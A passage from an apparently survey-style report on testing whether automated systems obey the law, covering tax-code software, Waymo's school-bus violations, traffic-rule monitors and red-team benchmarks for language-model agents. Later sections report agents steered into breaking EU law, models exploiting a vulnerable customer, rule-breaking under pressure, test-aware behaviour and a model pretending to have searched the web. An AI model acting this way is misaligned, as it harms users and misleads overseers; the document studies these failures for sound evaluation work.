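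The builders' confidence was a poor guide to quality. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a legal advice website. Fifteen would have let court clerks use it to decide cases, but none of the law students agreed to that use.

### Testing rules on real cases

Real cases can expose a misreading of the law because their outcomes don't depend on the person who wrote the code. The French tax authority has unusually good test cases for this, which its lawyers have built by hand for years. Each one describes a household's tax return. The authority calculates income tax with a program of about 92,000 lines, written in a language it designed around 1990.

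Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko built a new system to run that program (*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, 2020). They needed more than a year to work out exactly how the old language behaved, partly because it treats an empty box on a tax form differently from a zero. The new system matched the expected result in all 476 usable test cases. Many of the authority's other cases were out of date and described situations that the current tax code would reject.

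The lawyers' cases covered a limited variety of households, so Merigoux and colleagues also generated about 30,000 new ones and reduced them to a set of 275. These revealed a few bugs that the lawyers' cases had missed, which came from how the new system optimised the code and translated it into other programming languages rather than from a misreading of the law.

The perfect score is strong evidence that the new system calculates tax as the authority does, but weaker evidence that the authority reads the law correctly, because Merigoux and colleagues reused the authority's encoded rules. If those rules wrongly denied some households a tax credit, the new system would too. The lawyers' tests would reveal the error only if they included such a household and the lawyers had read the law differently from the programmers.

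Companies can run similar tests on their own procedures. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) reports the development and evaluation of Regorous, a program that checks business processes against regulations. When a program like this flags a step in a company's complaint handling, for example, compliance staff can decide whether the violation is real. Their review finds false alarms, but finding violations the program missed requires an audit of the procedures that doesn't rely on its results.

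For traffic rules, police officers or traffic lawyers could watch recordings of real overtaking and label each manoeuvre before a checker processes it. The recordings would need to include the conditions mentioned in the rules, such as fog.

Decisions by courts and regulators, such as the one against TikTok, could serve as test cases for a legal checker for data transfers. But disputes reach a court or regulator because something has probably gone wrong or the law is unclear, so these decisions provide little evidence about routine transfers. The test set also needs ordinary cases, including many lawful ones.

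Second, a written decision presents facts that a judge has already sorted into legal categories. If a tester enters "the user gave valid consent", the checker only has to repeat that conclusion. The tester should instead enter what the company told the user and what the user clicked. The six bankruptcy tools also relied on a legal conclusion as input when they asked users whether they faced undue hardship, so any error in the user's answer would pass into the advice.

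### Building a ground truth from several lawyers

Where there are no decided cases, lawyers can supply the answers. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, in work applied to the GDPR, point out that legal experts need to validate a formal version of a law but are unlikely to know the notation. One solution is to ask them about cases in plain language instead. For the data-transfer agent, this could work as follows:

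1. Researchers write descriptions of transfers, using raw facts and leaving out legal conclusions.
2. At least two data protection lawyers label each one "lawful", "unlawful" or "unsettled". They work separately and don't see the checker's rules or verdicts.
3. The researchers measure how far the lawyers agree.
4. The lawyers discuss the cases on which they differ. If one of them missed a fact, they correct the label. If they still disagree about the law, they label the case "unsettled".
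5. The researchers fix the labels, with the date and jurisdiction, and only then run the checker.

The last step stops developers from relabeling a case as "unsettled" just because their checker got it wrong. The date matters because a later judgment can change the right answer.

A simple percentage can exaggerate how well the lawyers agree. If nearly all transfers are lawful, two lawyers who label most of them "lawful" without reading carefully will often give the same answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

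κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the lawyers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Imagine that two lawyers label 100 transfers and, in this first round, neither uses "unsettled":

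| | Lawyer B: lawful | Lawyer B: unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A: lawful** | 85 | 5 |
| **Lawyer A: unlawful** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 transfers, so *p*<sub>o</sub> = 0.90. Each calls 90% of the transfers lawful and 10% unlawful, so

*p*<sub>e</sub> = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The lawyers agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.44. It is low because, as the table shows, at least one lawyer called 15 of the transfers unlawful but both did so for only five. These 15 cases matter most for a legal checker, so researchers should report both counts as well as kappa. With three or more lawyers, they can use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure.

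Suppose the lawyers then discuss the ten disputed transfers, correct six labels and mark the other four "unsettled". The checker gives the right answer in 93 of the 96 settled cases, or 97%. Researchers should score the unsettled cases separately by counting how often the checker refers them to a person.

Article 49 could easily produce unsettled cases. Its title refers to "specific situations", so lawyers may disagree about whether a company can rely on consent for daily transfers. Pagallo's *Even Angels Need the Rules* contrasts two views of such cases in legal philosophy. Followers of Ronald Dworkin think that a hard case has a single right answer, which jurists can find from the principles behind the law. Followers of H. L. A. Hart think that some cases raise something new and require a reasonable compromise between competing interests. Researchers can use the label without choosing between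 these views, because on either one the checker shouldn't present a disputed answer as certain.

Even when the lawyers agree, they may be wrong. Two lawyers from the same firm may share a mistaken reading, and a later judgment could overturn a view the whole panel holds. Choosing lawyers from different backgrounds, including some who have worked for regulators and some who have represented users, would reduce the first risk.

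### What counts as correct for an ethical norm?

A court can eventually settle what the GDPR requires, but no court decides whether a safer server abroad is ethically better than a less safe one in the EU. The ethical checker in the 2025 data-transfer agent always prefers the safer server if both routes are legal. Researchers could judge that choice by at least three standards:

| Standard | How to test the choice | What it leaves untested |
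|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Ask specialists in ethics and data protection to compare the two routes without seeing the checker's choice. | Whether users would accept the choice, and whether other experts would agree |
| Judgement of the people affected | Explain both routes to users and ask which they would prefer for their own data. | Whether users understand the risks, and whether the choice is fair to a minority who disagree |
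| Consistency with a stated principle | Check that the agent always follows its published order of criteria. | Whether the order is a good one |

Consistency is the easiest to test, because a program can compare thousands of choices with the stated order. But an agent could consistently follow a terrible principle.

Experts can criticise the principle itself, but their answers may depend on their moral theory. Pagallo explains that a utilitarian would judge a robot's behaviour by its outcomes, a deontologist by the intent behind it, and a virtue ethicist by what makes life good or bad. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about a transfer and still judge it differently. Choosing only experts who share a theory would raise the agreement figure, but it would not make their theory correct.

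Users know better than experts how they feel about their data leaving the EU, but they may not know how likely each server is to suffer a security breach. Knowing this could change their preferences, so a survey should tell them. It should also report how answers differ between groups. If 80% of users prefer the safer server and 20% want their data to stay in the EU, an average would not show that disagreement, which the company could resolve by letting each user choose.

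Researchers can use all three standards together, as long as they report the results separately. If the agent follows its stated order but most users reject the result, the company needs to reconsider the order. If users and experts both accept the order but the agent departs from it, the programmers need to fix the code. A single ethics score would not show whether the problem was in the order or the code.

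None of the three can replace the legal check. Pagallo argues that no single moral theory can determine how the law should bind robots, because a person's intentions matter under only some legal rules. For example, a manufacturer can be liable for harm that it neither intended nor caused through carelessness. An agent that satisfied every ethicist and every user could still send data to a country where the GDPR prohibits sending it.

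## What have automated vehicles shown about obeying the law on public roads?

Driverless taxis have to follow detailed traffic law on every trip. They drive among people who never agreed to take part in a test, and police, school districts and regulators can catch them breaking the law. Few other autonomous agents have operated for so long under such specific laws with so many outsiders watching, which makes driverless vehicles the most informative case of compliance in real use.

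Automated vehicles aren't necessarily examples of the architectures described so far. A robotaxi company doesn't have to build a separate legal checker, and its traffic rules may be spread through the software for perception, prediction and planning. We can therefore learn more from the vehicles' record about how to validate compliance than about whether any one architecture works.

### How the school bus violations came to light

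In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped for students and is flashing its red lights. They may go on only when the bus moves, its driver waves them past or the lights go off. The rule has an exception for a bus on a separate roadway, but otherwise it needs little interpretation.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in Austin, Atlanta and other US cities. In September 2025, one of its taxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October, after a media report about the incident. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

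The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its own video. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The footage showed violations by Waymo vehicles going back to the first week of the school year. None of the bus drivers had reported any, the district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

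Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations that the district had found by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a vehicle drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

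### The fault and the fix

Waymo had also noticed the problem, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted in December. Its vehicles had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a vehicle stopping for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

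Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions and had traced 12 citations to the fault.

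The violations continued, but those from the first weeks may not show that the updates failed. The district complained that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the last of the 19 was on 14 November. The rollout took until 17 November, so some or all of those five vehicles may still have had the old software.

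A violation on 1 December is better evidence. A Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a school district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

One of the January violations had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote worker. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, reconstructed the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker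 answered no, and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The vehicle moved off because a person gave it false information, not because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. The November fix may therefore have corrected the fault it was meant to correct.

### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and later added a violation on 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

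On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA can demand another recall after a recall query, but the query itself isn't a finding that the fix failed.

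NHTSA's statement that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the fix is hard to reconcile with the Austin school district's figures, in which 19 of the 24 violations came before the fix was complete. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that the district hadn't counted by January, or it left out some of the early ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

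The fix could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it. Suppose there were 20 violations in the 12 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 weeks after. The weekly rate would have halved, from 1.7 to 0.8. If Waymo's vehicles also drove more in the later period, the rate per encounter would have fallen further.

### What testing had missed

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the fault. Those miles were real-world evidence, but they came from earlier software. A company that updates its vehicles every few weeks has to work out after each release how much of its old evidence still applies.

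The fault also depended on an interaction between two parts of the software. The feature for clearing the way had not previously caused this behaviour, and the new prediction method might have looked like an improvement in tests of prediction alone. To find the fault in simulation, a tester would have needed a scenario in which the vehicle was waiting for a school bus and also appeared to be blocking it. Details of Waymo's pre-release testing aren't public. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for details of all relevant tests and simulations, including the measures Waymo used to judge them.

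In the terms used for the data-transfer agent, the vehicle had two norms, staying stopped for the bus and keeping out of its way, and gave the wrong one priority. A separate legal checker might have prevented this by rejecting any plan to pass a bus with its signals on. On 12 January, however, the checker would have started from the remote worker's false answer too, so it would not have helped unless it could overrule the worker.

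The tests of the fix didn't predict the later violations either. Waymo reported "successful validation" before it installed the update. In early December, the district lent the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo vehicles. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its work with the district involved collecting data on light patterns and conditions (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). A session like that can show whether cameras recognise the flashing lights on different buses, but it is a poor test of what a vehicle does at rush hour when the cars around it ignore the bus, or of whether a remote worker hundreds of miles away reads the scene correctly.

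The remote worker is part of the system that has to obey the law, so validation should cover the worker's answers too. Waymo could show its remote staff recorded scenes of school buses, some with active signals and some without, and count the mistakes. It would also need to know how often vehicles request help near school buses, since an error rate of one in 100 matters more if they request it at every bus.

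### How often did the vehicles break the rule?

Twenty-four violations could be a high or a low rate, depending on how many stopped school buses the vehicles met, so NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one.

The closest public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, who wrote that the company's vehicles safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States" (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The figure can't serve as the denominator for Austin's violations because it covers the whole country. An "encounter" might also include a bus that is driving along, which gives a vehicle no opportunity to break the rule.

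The violation rate depends on how many buses with active signals Waymo vehicles in Austin met each week, and that number is missing. At 1.5 violations a week, the rate would be 0.15% if they met 1,000 such buses and 1.5% if they met 100.

The same missing data prevents a comparison with human drivers. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the camera programme. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's vehicles would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.8% of the total. They did better than the average driver in Austin only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

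The counts also depend on how cities monitor for violations. Austin found its violations because every bus had a camera, and a city without cameras could have just as many and record none. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed. If any of the nine came before that release, the fault in the recall can't explain all of them.

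The cameras had a great advantage as a source of ground truth because they did not belong to the vehicle's operator. A log based on the information the vehicle acted on would have shown a bus without active signals on 12 January, and therefore no violation.

### How authorities record violations

US authorities record crashes more systematically than traffic violations. Companies must report collisions to NHTSA within one day, five days or about 45 days, depending on severity, according to the City of Austin's website. A vehicle that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not appear in those data.

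Tickets fill part of the gap. Austin's bus cameras work on driverless vehicles because the district sends the ticket to the registered owner, in this case Waymo. But the number of tickets is a poor measure of how dangerous or varied the violations are. Of the 83 tickets Waymo had received in Austin, 64 were for the same parking behavior, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Fixing that behavior would cut the total by 77% but would not make children at bus stops any safer.

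In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo vehicle after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket, because in California a ticket for a moving violation goes to a driver. From July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 allows officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the agency that grants the company's permits.

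These notices should create an official record of violations of many traffic rules, not just the one that bus cameras detect. The record will include only violations that officers see and decide to write up. A rise in notices could mean worse driving, a larger fleet or more attentive police. To tell these apart, the department would need to know how far the vehicles drove and how often each rule applied.

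Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. It travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so neither a single violation nor a month without one is enough to determine whether it qualifies. The Act leaves open how low the risk must be, and whether the same level should apply to stopping a few centimetres over a line and to passing a school bus.

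### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Police officers and bus cameras catch only some violations. A *traffic-rule monitor* can in principle check every second of a recorded drive. It needs the rule written as a formula and a record of each vehicle's position and speed.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) wrote such formulas for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. One covers the distance between vehicles. German law says that drivers must normally stay far enough back to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. Simplified, the formula is

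□ (same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in → gap ≥ *d*<sub>safe</sub>)

A *cut-in* is when another vehicle moves into the space ahead. The safe distance comes from comparing where the two vehicles would stop:

*d*<sub>safe</sub> = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*c*

Here *v* is the following car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, *t* is the follower's reaction time, and *b* and *c* are how hard the two cars can brake.

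Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a gap of 28 m. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower reacts in one second, the two braking distances cancel out and the safe distance is 30 × 1 = 30 m. The follower is 2 m too close. Other assumptions give other verdicts:

| Reaction time | Braking (follower / car ahead) | Safe distance | Verdict on a 28 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
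| 0.5 seconds | 8 / 8 m/s² | 15 m | Complies |
| 1 second | 8 / 8 m/s² | 30 m | Violates |
| 1 second | 6 / 8 m/s² | 49 m | Violates |

The law doesn't specify a reaction time or braking strength, so the researcher has to choose them. A computer may react faster than a person, so the same gap could be lawful for a driverless car and unlawful for a human driver. At this speed, Germany's stiffer penalties for tailgating begin when the gap in metres is less than a quarter of the speedometer reading in km/h, or 27 m here. The monitor in the second row would report a violation at a gap too large for those penalties.

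Strict formulas also flag drivers for other people's actions. If a car cuts in and leaves a gap of 22 m when the safe distance is 30 m, the driver behind is too close despite having done nothing wrong. If that driver brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the gap grows and the safe distance shrinks, and the driver complies again after about 1.5 seconds. Without the exemption for recent cut-ins, the monitor would count this sensible reaction as a violation.

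Measurement errors can also make a lawful driver appear to break the law. If the car ahead is travelling at 30 metres per second but the recording shows 29, the safe distance in the second row rises from 30 m to almost 34 m, and a driver with a gap of 32 m appears to be too close. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how far each driver fell short of the safe distance instead of just whether they did, since a shortfall of 2 m could be measurement error and one of 20 m probably isn't.

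They also have to decide what counts as one violation. A car that follows too closely for ten minutes commits one violation if the whole episode counts once, but 6,000 if a monitor checks ten times a second and counts each check. A published violation rate means little unless the unit is also stated.

People break some traffic rules so often that a car that always obeyed them would be unusual. The UK's Department for Transport measures speeds automatically where traffic flows freely, and in 2023 it found more than four in ten cars over the limit on motorways and on 30 mph roads. The denominator is clear because every passing car has an opportunity to speed. Developers therefore have to choose between a car that never speeds, which may frustrate the drivers behind it, and one that matches the traffic, which breaks the law on most trips.

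The school bus rule needs no braking estimates and fits in one line:

□ (bus stopped for students ∧ signals on ∧ no wave from its driver → car does not pass)

For a rule this clear, the monitor's result depends mostly on the facts it is given. Those facts need to come from a source other than the vehicle, as they do for the monitor that Collenette and colleagues suggested for their Highway Code program.

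### Lawful driving and safe driving

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo cited its crash record. It claimed a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures may well be right, and they matter more to most people than parking tickets do, but they don't measure whether the vehicles obey the law. A vehicle could pass school buses illegally for months without crashing, and none of the school bus violations that Waymo traced to the fault involved a collision.

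Suppose that one illegal pass in 10,000 ends with a child being hit. The expected number of collisions in 24 passes would be 0.0024, so there would almost certainly be none, and their absence wouldn't show that the behaviour was safe. Drivers must stop every time because nobody can tell in advance which pass will hit a child. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before it decided on the recall. That comparison helps to measure the risk, but Texas law doesn't excuse a driver because others do the same.

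A crash can also happen without an obvious violation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its vehicle had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining how the vehicle was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit. Even if it did, the formula for a speed limit can't determine whether 17 mph was careful enough on a street full of children.

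Crash statistics might take a long time to reveal the risk from other violations. In an earlier investigation, NHTSA examined Waymo vehicles that had appeared to disobey traffic controls, including some that drove into construction zones. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because vehicles could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, without waiting for crash figures to get worse.

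## Do simulated tests predict how language-model agents comply in real use?

Most evidence about whether companies' software agents obey the law comes from simulations, because outsiders can't watch these agents answer emails or update staff records. Waymo's violations were easier for outsiders to detect because its vehicles drive on public roads and school buses carry cameras. Many software agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that processes instructions and selects which tools to use.

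The legal checker in the 2025 data-transfer agent stores its norms as Prolog rules that a person can read. A language model gets its norms from its instructions or learns them during training. Nobody can look up the rule the model follows, so testers have to infer it from what the model does.

The same input can also produce different results, because developers usually let a language model pick its words partly at random. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) gave their model-based checker the same text five times, and it scored the text 0.95 three times and 0.88 twice. Testers therefore need to run each case more than once on a language model, although one run is enough for a Prolog program.

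A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently. This problem does not arise with a Prolog program, which returns the same result whether the facts it is given are real or invented.

### Steering an agent towards a violation

LARA is a free public tool for testing whether agents obey EU law, which Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* introduced in 2026. Aithos is a foundation that researches how AI systems make decisions. A LARA test works like this:

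1. The tester picks a legal provision and a setting in which a company might use the agent. The first release has ten fixed scenarios, four for principles of the GDPR and six for provisions of the EU AI Act.
2. The tested model receives realistic instructions and simulated tools, such as email, customer records and a calendar. It can't carry out the instructions without breaking the provision.
3. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the tools' replies. It steers the conversation towards the violation and tries to overcome any resistance, and it can read the tested model's reasoning while it does so.
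4. Three more models judge the conversation against the text of the law and mark it as a pass or a fail.
5. Human experts, including lawyers, review the verdicts and overrule those they consider wrong.

In one scenario, an elderly customer is worried by routine messages from her device about a low battery and a software update. The agent's instructions tell it to try to sell every customer an upgrade. The AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but all the tested models used her worries to press her to buy.

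Aithos ran the ten scenarios on 12 models, more than 3,000 times in total. Average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Aithos also writes that every model broke the provisions most of the time, which is inconsistent with the 54% figure. The models broke the law in 80% of runs involving practices that the AI Act bans outright.

The human experts agreed with 96.7% of the AI judges' verdicts. They disagreed with about 100 in 3,000, too few to change the overall picture. But the experts saw the judges' verdicts before giving their own, and people who see an answer first tend to agree with it more often than people who label cases blind. Aithos also doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another. At least two of the three judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were among the models being tested.

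Some verdicts also depend on how one reads the law. In another scenario, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace communications. Every model provided it, and Aithos counts this as a breach of the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. However, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, so lawyers could argue either way about an agent that only reads messages, and "unsettled" might be a better label than "fail".

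### Why a steered rate is not an ordinary rate

Aithos says its compliance rates don't generalise to real deployments. In every run, LARA puts the agent in a conflict between its instructions and the law, and an auditor pushes the agent towards breaking the law. In ordinary use, many conversations contain no such conflict, and few users try to make the agent break a particular law.

If a share *p* of real requests comes with pressure to break a norm, then

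overall compliance = *p* × (compliance under pressure) + (1 − *p*) × (compliance without it)

A steered test estimates only compliance under pressure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, used a benchmark called MAC-Bench to measure several models' compliance both with and without pressure. GPT-5 scored 99.1% on neutral requests, but 35.2% when a request was presented as coming from a senior executive and had an urgent deadline. If one real request in 100 came with that much pressure, its overall score would be about 98.5%. If one in ten did, it would be 92.7%. Working out which figure is closer to the score in real use requires records of real requests, just as working out Waymo's violation rate requires knowing how many stopped buses its vehicles met.

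A steered rate can still be a fair guide to real use where the pressure adds little. A manager who doesn't know the law might make the team leader's request on any working day. If the ban does cover that request, the models' failure in every run suggests that they would usually fail in an office too. But LARA can't estimate how often managers make such requests.

Steered tests are also useful for comparing agents. None of the agents in LARA had a separate legal checker, and their instructions didn't tell them to follow the law. A company could run the same scenarios with and without a checker to see how many violations the checker prevents.

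### What MAC-Bench measures

LARA's ten scenarios cover ten provisions. MAC-Bench covers far more because language models built nearly all of it. One model converted legal and security texts, including the GDPR, the AI Act and China's personal information law, into 847 rules. Other models wrote tasks in which following a rule gets in the way of finishing the job, and built mock databases, servers and files for the agent to use. This produced 4,128 scenarios. An auditor program then checks the log of everything the agent did, which catches violations that wouldn't show up in the agent's final answer, such as opening records it didn't need.

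The *compliance rate* is 100% minus the average severity of the violations in the log, not the share of runs without a violation. Under combined pressure, it ranged from 18.2% to 52.1% across 12 models. These figures can't be compared directly with LARA's, though they look similar, partly because MAC-Bench told its agents to follow the GDPR and security rules and LARA did not.

The compliance rate also depends on the software around the model. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-4o under the same pressure in several agent frameworks, which are programs that organise how a model plans and uses tools. Its compliance rate was 38.5% in AutoGen, which splits the work among several agents, and 72.1% in ReAct, where a single agent reasons before each step. A company that tests a model in one framework and deploys it in another may get a very different result.

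Two further scores combine compliance with success at the task. One multiplies the two rates, so an agent that finishes half of its tasks and obeys the rules in half of its runs scores 25%. It gets the same score whether half of its runs are both lawful and successful, because it obeyed the rules only in the runs it finished, or none are, because it obeyed them only in the runs it failed.

The other score, the *Machiavellian Gap*, is meant to detect agents that break rules to get the job done:

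gap = |(fall in compliance under pressure) − (fall in success under pressure)|

Because the gap is an absolute value, it can give the same score to an agent that refuses tasks and one that breaks rules. If an agent responds to pressure by refusing 60% of its tasks and never breaks a rule, its gap is |0 − 60| = 60 points. An agent that finishes every task while its compliance falls by 60 points also has a gap of 60. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by subtracting compliance from success, which would give the refusing agent a negative number.

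The biggest weakness is the ground truth, because a model extracts the rules and the auditor may also be a model. The paper's main text doesn't mention lawyers checking either the rules or the verdicts, so a misreading of the GDPR could go unnoticed in all 4,128 scenarios.

### Scores that don't measure an agent's conduct

Other projects have proposed model-based compliance checkers and ways to rate agents, but their evaluations are further from real use. *COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four checkers score a request on digital sovereignty, carbon emissions, legal compliance and ethics. The checkers use a language model, with or without extracts from a reference document such as the AI Act. Dessureault and colleagues tested each checker on ten cases.

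They then used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare the explanations the model gave with and without the document. For the legal checker, the similarity ranged from 66% to 79%, and the document lowered the compliance score in five of the ten cases. The document therefore changed the model's answers, but the test can't show whether it improved them, because no person labelled the cases. Dessureault and colleagues conclude that the documents made the explanations more coherent, but comparing two explanations with each other can't establish that either.

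COMPASS also can't yet choose actions based on its scores. Dessureault and colleagues left that step for a later version, so they had no agent whose behaviour they could test.

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault have since tested the legal checker against labels they wrote themselves. It classified all 15 texts correctly, but with so few texts, that result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. The texts were also easy: short statements by invented governments, such as one announcing a ban on exporting essential medicines to another country's civilians. Every score was either at most 0.05 or at least 0.88, so the test provides no evidence about borderline cases. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault say the result does not measure accuracy in realistic conditions.

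The checker may not have used the law. It received the same short summary of three passages from its 13 legal documents for every text. A model could recognise a ban on medicines as unlawful without that summary, and the researchers didn't run the test without it.

*EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes rating agents from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, including privacy and accountability. It describes a protocol for future tests, which would use invented data in closed environments, but reports no results. The paper presents the framework as a practical way to assess regulatory compliance. However, privacy counts for 15% of the overall score, so an agent with no points for privacy and full marks for everything else would score 8.5 out of 10.

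### Checking forecasts against real conversations

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts real behaviour is to make a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method has four steps:

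1. Take real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a language model to count how many replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool.
4. After release, count the same things in the same way in real conversations with the new model.

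Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had caused trouble before. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is good evidence that tests built from hard cases are a poor guide to changes in ordinary use.

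The forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were less impressive. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast can achieve that largely by ranking common and rare kinds correctly. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts the researchers fixed before they looked at the outcomes, the method was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold.

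The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. When they removed those differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

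None of the 20 categories covered compliance with a particular law, and the main study examined chat rather than agents that act for a user. The same automated graders counted misbehaviour before and after release, so a consistent grading mistake would not show up as a forecasting error. A sample of one million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

The method could still work for compliance. The job company could replay last month's requests with a new version of its data-transfer agent and count the unlawful transfers it attempts. A month after release, the company could compare that forecast with the count from real use. Lawyers would need to label a sample of the transfers from both the replay and real use to check the two counts.

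Outsiders usually have no access to such records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 64% of the time, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which made it better than chance but much less useful than recent private data.

### The problem of simulated tools

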